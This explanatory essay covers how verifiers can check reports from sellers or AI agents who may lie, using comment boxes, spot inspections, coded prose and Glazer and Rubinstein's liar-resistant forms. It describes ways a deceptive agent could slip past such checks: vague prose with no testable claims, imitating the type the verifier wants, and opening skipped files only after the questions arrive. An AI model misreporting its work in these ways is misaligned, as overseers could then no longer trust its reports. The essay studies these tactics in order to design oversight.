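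A careful liar will choose details that nobody can check, such as how quietly the bearings ran last Tuesday. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Bruno Verschuere, Glynis Bogaard and Ewout Meijer found that truthful statements contained more checkable details than false ones, by about half a standard deviation. If the counts follow normal distributions, a randomly chosen truthful statement would contain more checkable details than a randomly chosen false one only about 64% of the time. Results vary between studies, and some have found no difference. Timothy Luke argued in 2019 that small samples and selective publication may have exaggerated many reported signs of lying.

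AI developers read models' written reasoning to spot misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which makes its reasoning less reliable for this purpose.

### A comment box that can only count against the agent

The buyer could keep the ten-row table and add a comment box, with the rule that a comment can lead to rejection but can't make up for a bad row. Any report that passes under this rule would also have passed with the table alone, so the box can't raise the false acceptance rate as long as sellers fill in the rows as before.

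A deceptive seller can leave the comment box empty. An honest seller can now mention the drifting gauge but may lose the sale as a result, and many sellers who would never write a false entry might still keep quiet. The buyer could make disclosure less risky by responding to a comment with a new inspection instead of a rejection.

This rule doesn't help the mechanic who replaced component 4 with an equivalent part, because the mechanic needs the comment to count in the pump's favour. The buyer could again let a comment trigger an inspection, then accept the pump if the new part is sound. The inspection rather than the comment would raise the verdict, so a seller would gain nothing from an unsupported excuse.

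The buyer also can't assume that people will use the box well. Of the 11,216 free-text entries in the stroke registry, 2,068 consisted only of "yes" or "no".

### Questions the verifier chooses afterwards

The buyer could instead let the seller write freely and then choose what to inspect. Suppose one of the pump's ten components is faulty, the seller describes seven of them, and the buyer has time to inspect three. A seller who expects the buyer to make the obvious choice and inspect the three omitted components will describe the faulty one as sound and leave out three sound ones.

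Mixing the two approaches doesn't solve the problem. The buyer inspects three of the ten components, so in at least one group, the described or the omitted, each component has at most a 30% chance of inspection. A seller who knows the buyer's method can put the fault in that group. Choosing three of the ten at random catches the fault 30% of the time, so that is the most the buyer can guarantee against a seller who doesn't mind lying. Inspecting mainly the omitted components works better if the seller dislikes stating a falsehood or faces a penalty for it.

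This arrangement gives the honest seller back a lot, including the freedom to mention the gauge and explain anything that looks odd. With an AI agent, the verifier also needs to know when the agent did the work. An agent that skipped a file could open it after hearing the question and answer correctly, even though its original report was misleading. A log of its actions would show when it opened the file.

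### Prose that the verifier turns into a form

In a third arrangement, the agent writes prose and somebody else fills in the fields. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* describes such a system for aviation safety. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others describe incidents in their own words, and expert analysts add coded information for searching. The database keeps both, so a reader who doubts a code can check the narrative. But NASA doesn't verify the reports, so a verifier can use a code to certify only what the reporter wrote.

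To get a stronger certificate, the verifier would have to test the claims it extracts. An honest agent could then use its own words and explain its doubts, and the verifier would still have definite claims to check. But a deceptive agent could write sentences with no definite claim to extract, such as "component 7 performed as expected", or leave out component 7.

The verifier can list the required subjects in advance and treat any subject without a testable claim as unanswered. This restores the buyer's ten-row table, except that the seller may fill it in with sentences. The buyer should also base the decision on the tested claims alone, because a favourable tone can still influence someone who reads the rest.

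Current AI models can probably extract claims from prose when nobody is trying to mislead them. GPT-5.4 did well on the stroke registry, but the doctors who wrote those entries had no reason to confuse it. Its score is weaker evidence of how well it would handle prose from an agent that knows how the verifier extracts claims.

### A form that is hard to lie on

Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, design forms that need no hard evidence. The form accepts honest people exactly when their true answers qualify. A liar has to invent a consistent set of answers, which the designer tries to make difficult.

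In one example, a verifier wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the form asks about each subject directly, a liar may notice that every successful applicant who said no to one subject said yes to the other two, and can then pass by following that pattern.

The verifier can instead ask about three books, each familiar only to people interested in a particular pair of subjects. A scholar interested in all three subjects knows all three books, a scholar interested in exactly two knows one, and anyone with fewer interests knows none. The verifier therefore accepts either three yeses or exactly one yes.

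Suppose the liar can notice only rules that link two answers, such as "everyone who says yes to the first book says no to the second". No such rule holds here, because answering yes or no about one book leaves both answers possible for each of the others. So the liar has to guess among eight responses, four of which are acceptable.

Adding four questions, one for each acceptable combination of interests, makes the form harder for a liar to pass. If the liar says yes to one of these, the rules reveal all the other answers, which gives four acceptable responses. If the liar says no to all four, the rules reveal nothing about the books, which gives eight more responses, all unacceptable. The liar can't tell these twelve responses apart, so they pass a third of the time.

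Longer forms can do much better. Suppose there are eight acceptable types. The verifier picks one of them and, for every group of four types that includes it, asks whether the applicant belongs to that group. There are 35 such groups, and the answer to one question never determines the answer to another. The liar can then give 2³⁵ possible responses, of which eight are acceptable, so the chance of passing is about one in 4.3 billion.

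The form can still exclude honest applicants. If they make a mistake on 2% of questions, only about half will answer all 35 correctly, and a verifier who insists on an exact match will reject the rest.

### Would such a form stop an AI system?

The result depends on the limits of the liar's reasoning. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with n acceptable types, a liar who can notice rules linking an answer to n − 1 others always passes, whatever the form. On the book form, noticing rules that link an answer to two others is enough.

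They also assume that the liar looks only at patterns in the accepted answers. The liar can't copy a particular accepted form or work back from the questions to the kind of person the verifier wants. They acknowledge that a liar who could work backwards would probably discover which types qualify and answer as one of them would.

I think a capable AI system could usually do this. It would probably know which subjects each book covers, and it could pretend to be a lawyer interested in economics and answer every question accordingly. Even small models are good at finding answers that fit together. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, answered 84% of questions about logic puzzles in which every clue has to hold at once. Choosing from the two to six options in those questions is easier than inventing a whole set of answers, but developers have since released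 much stronger models.

When the purpose of the form is obvious, the verifier can rarely hide which types it wants, and so can rarely keep the agent from knowing which to imitate. For example, an agent reporting on its review of 240 files can easily guess that the user hopes it read them all.

A form for an AI agent therefore has to ask for answers that the verifier can compare with something outside the form. For example, it could ask how many lines file 83 has and what the last function in file 140 is called, and software could check the answers. Knowing what the verifier wants wouldn't help an agent that hadn't opened those files. But the agent could still open them after seeing the questions and look up the answers, and it could count a file's lines without reading them.
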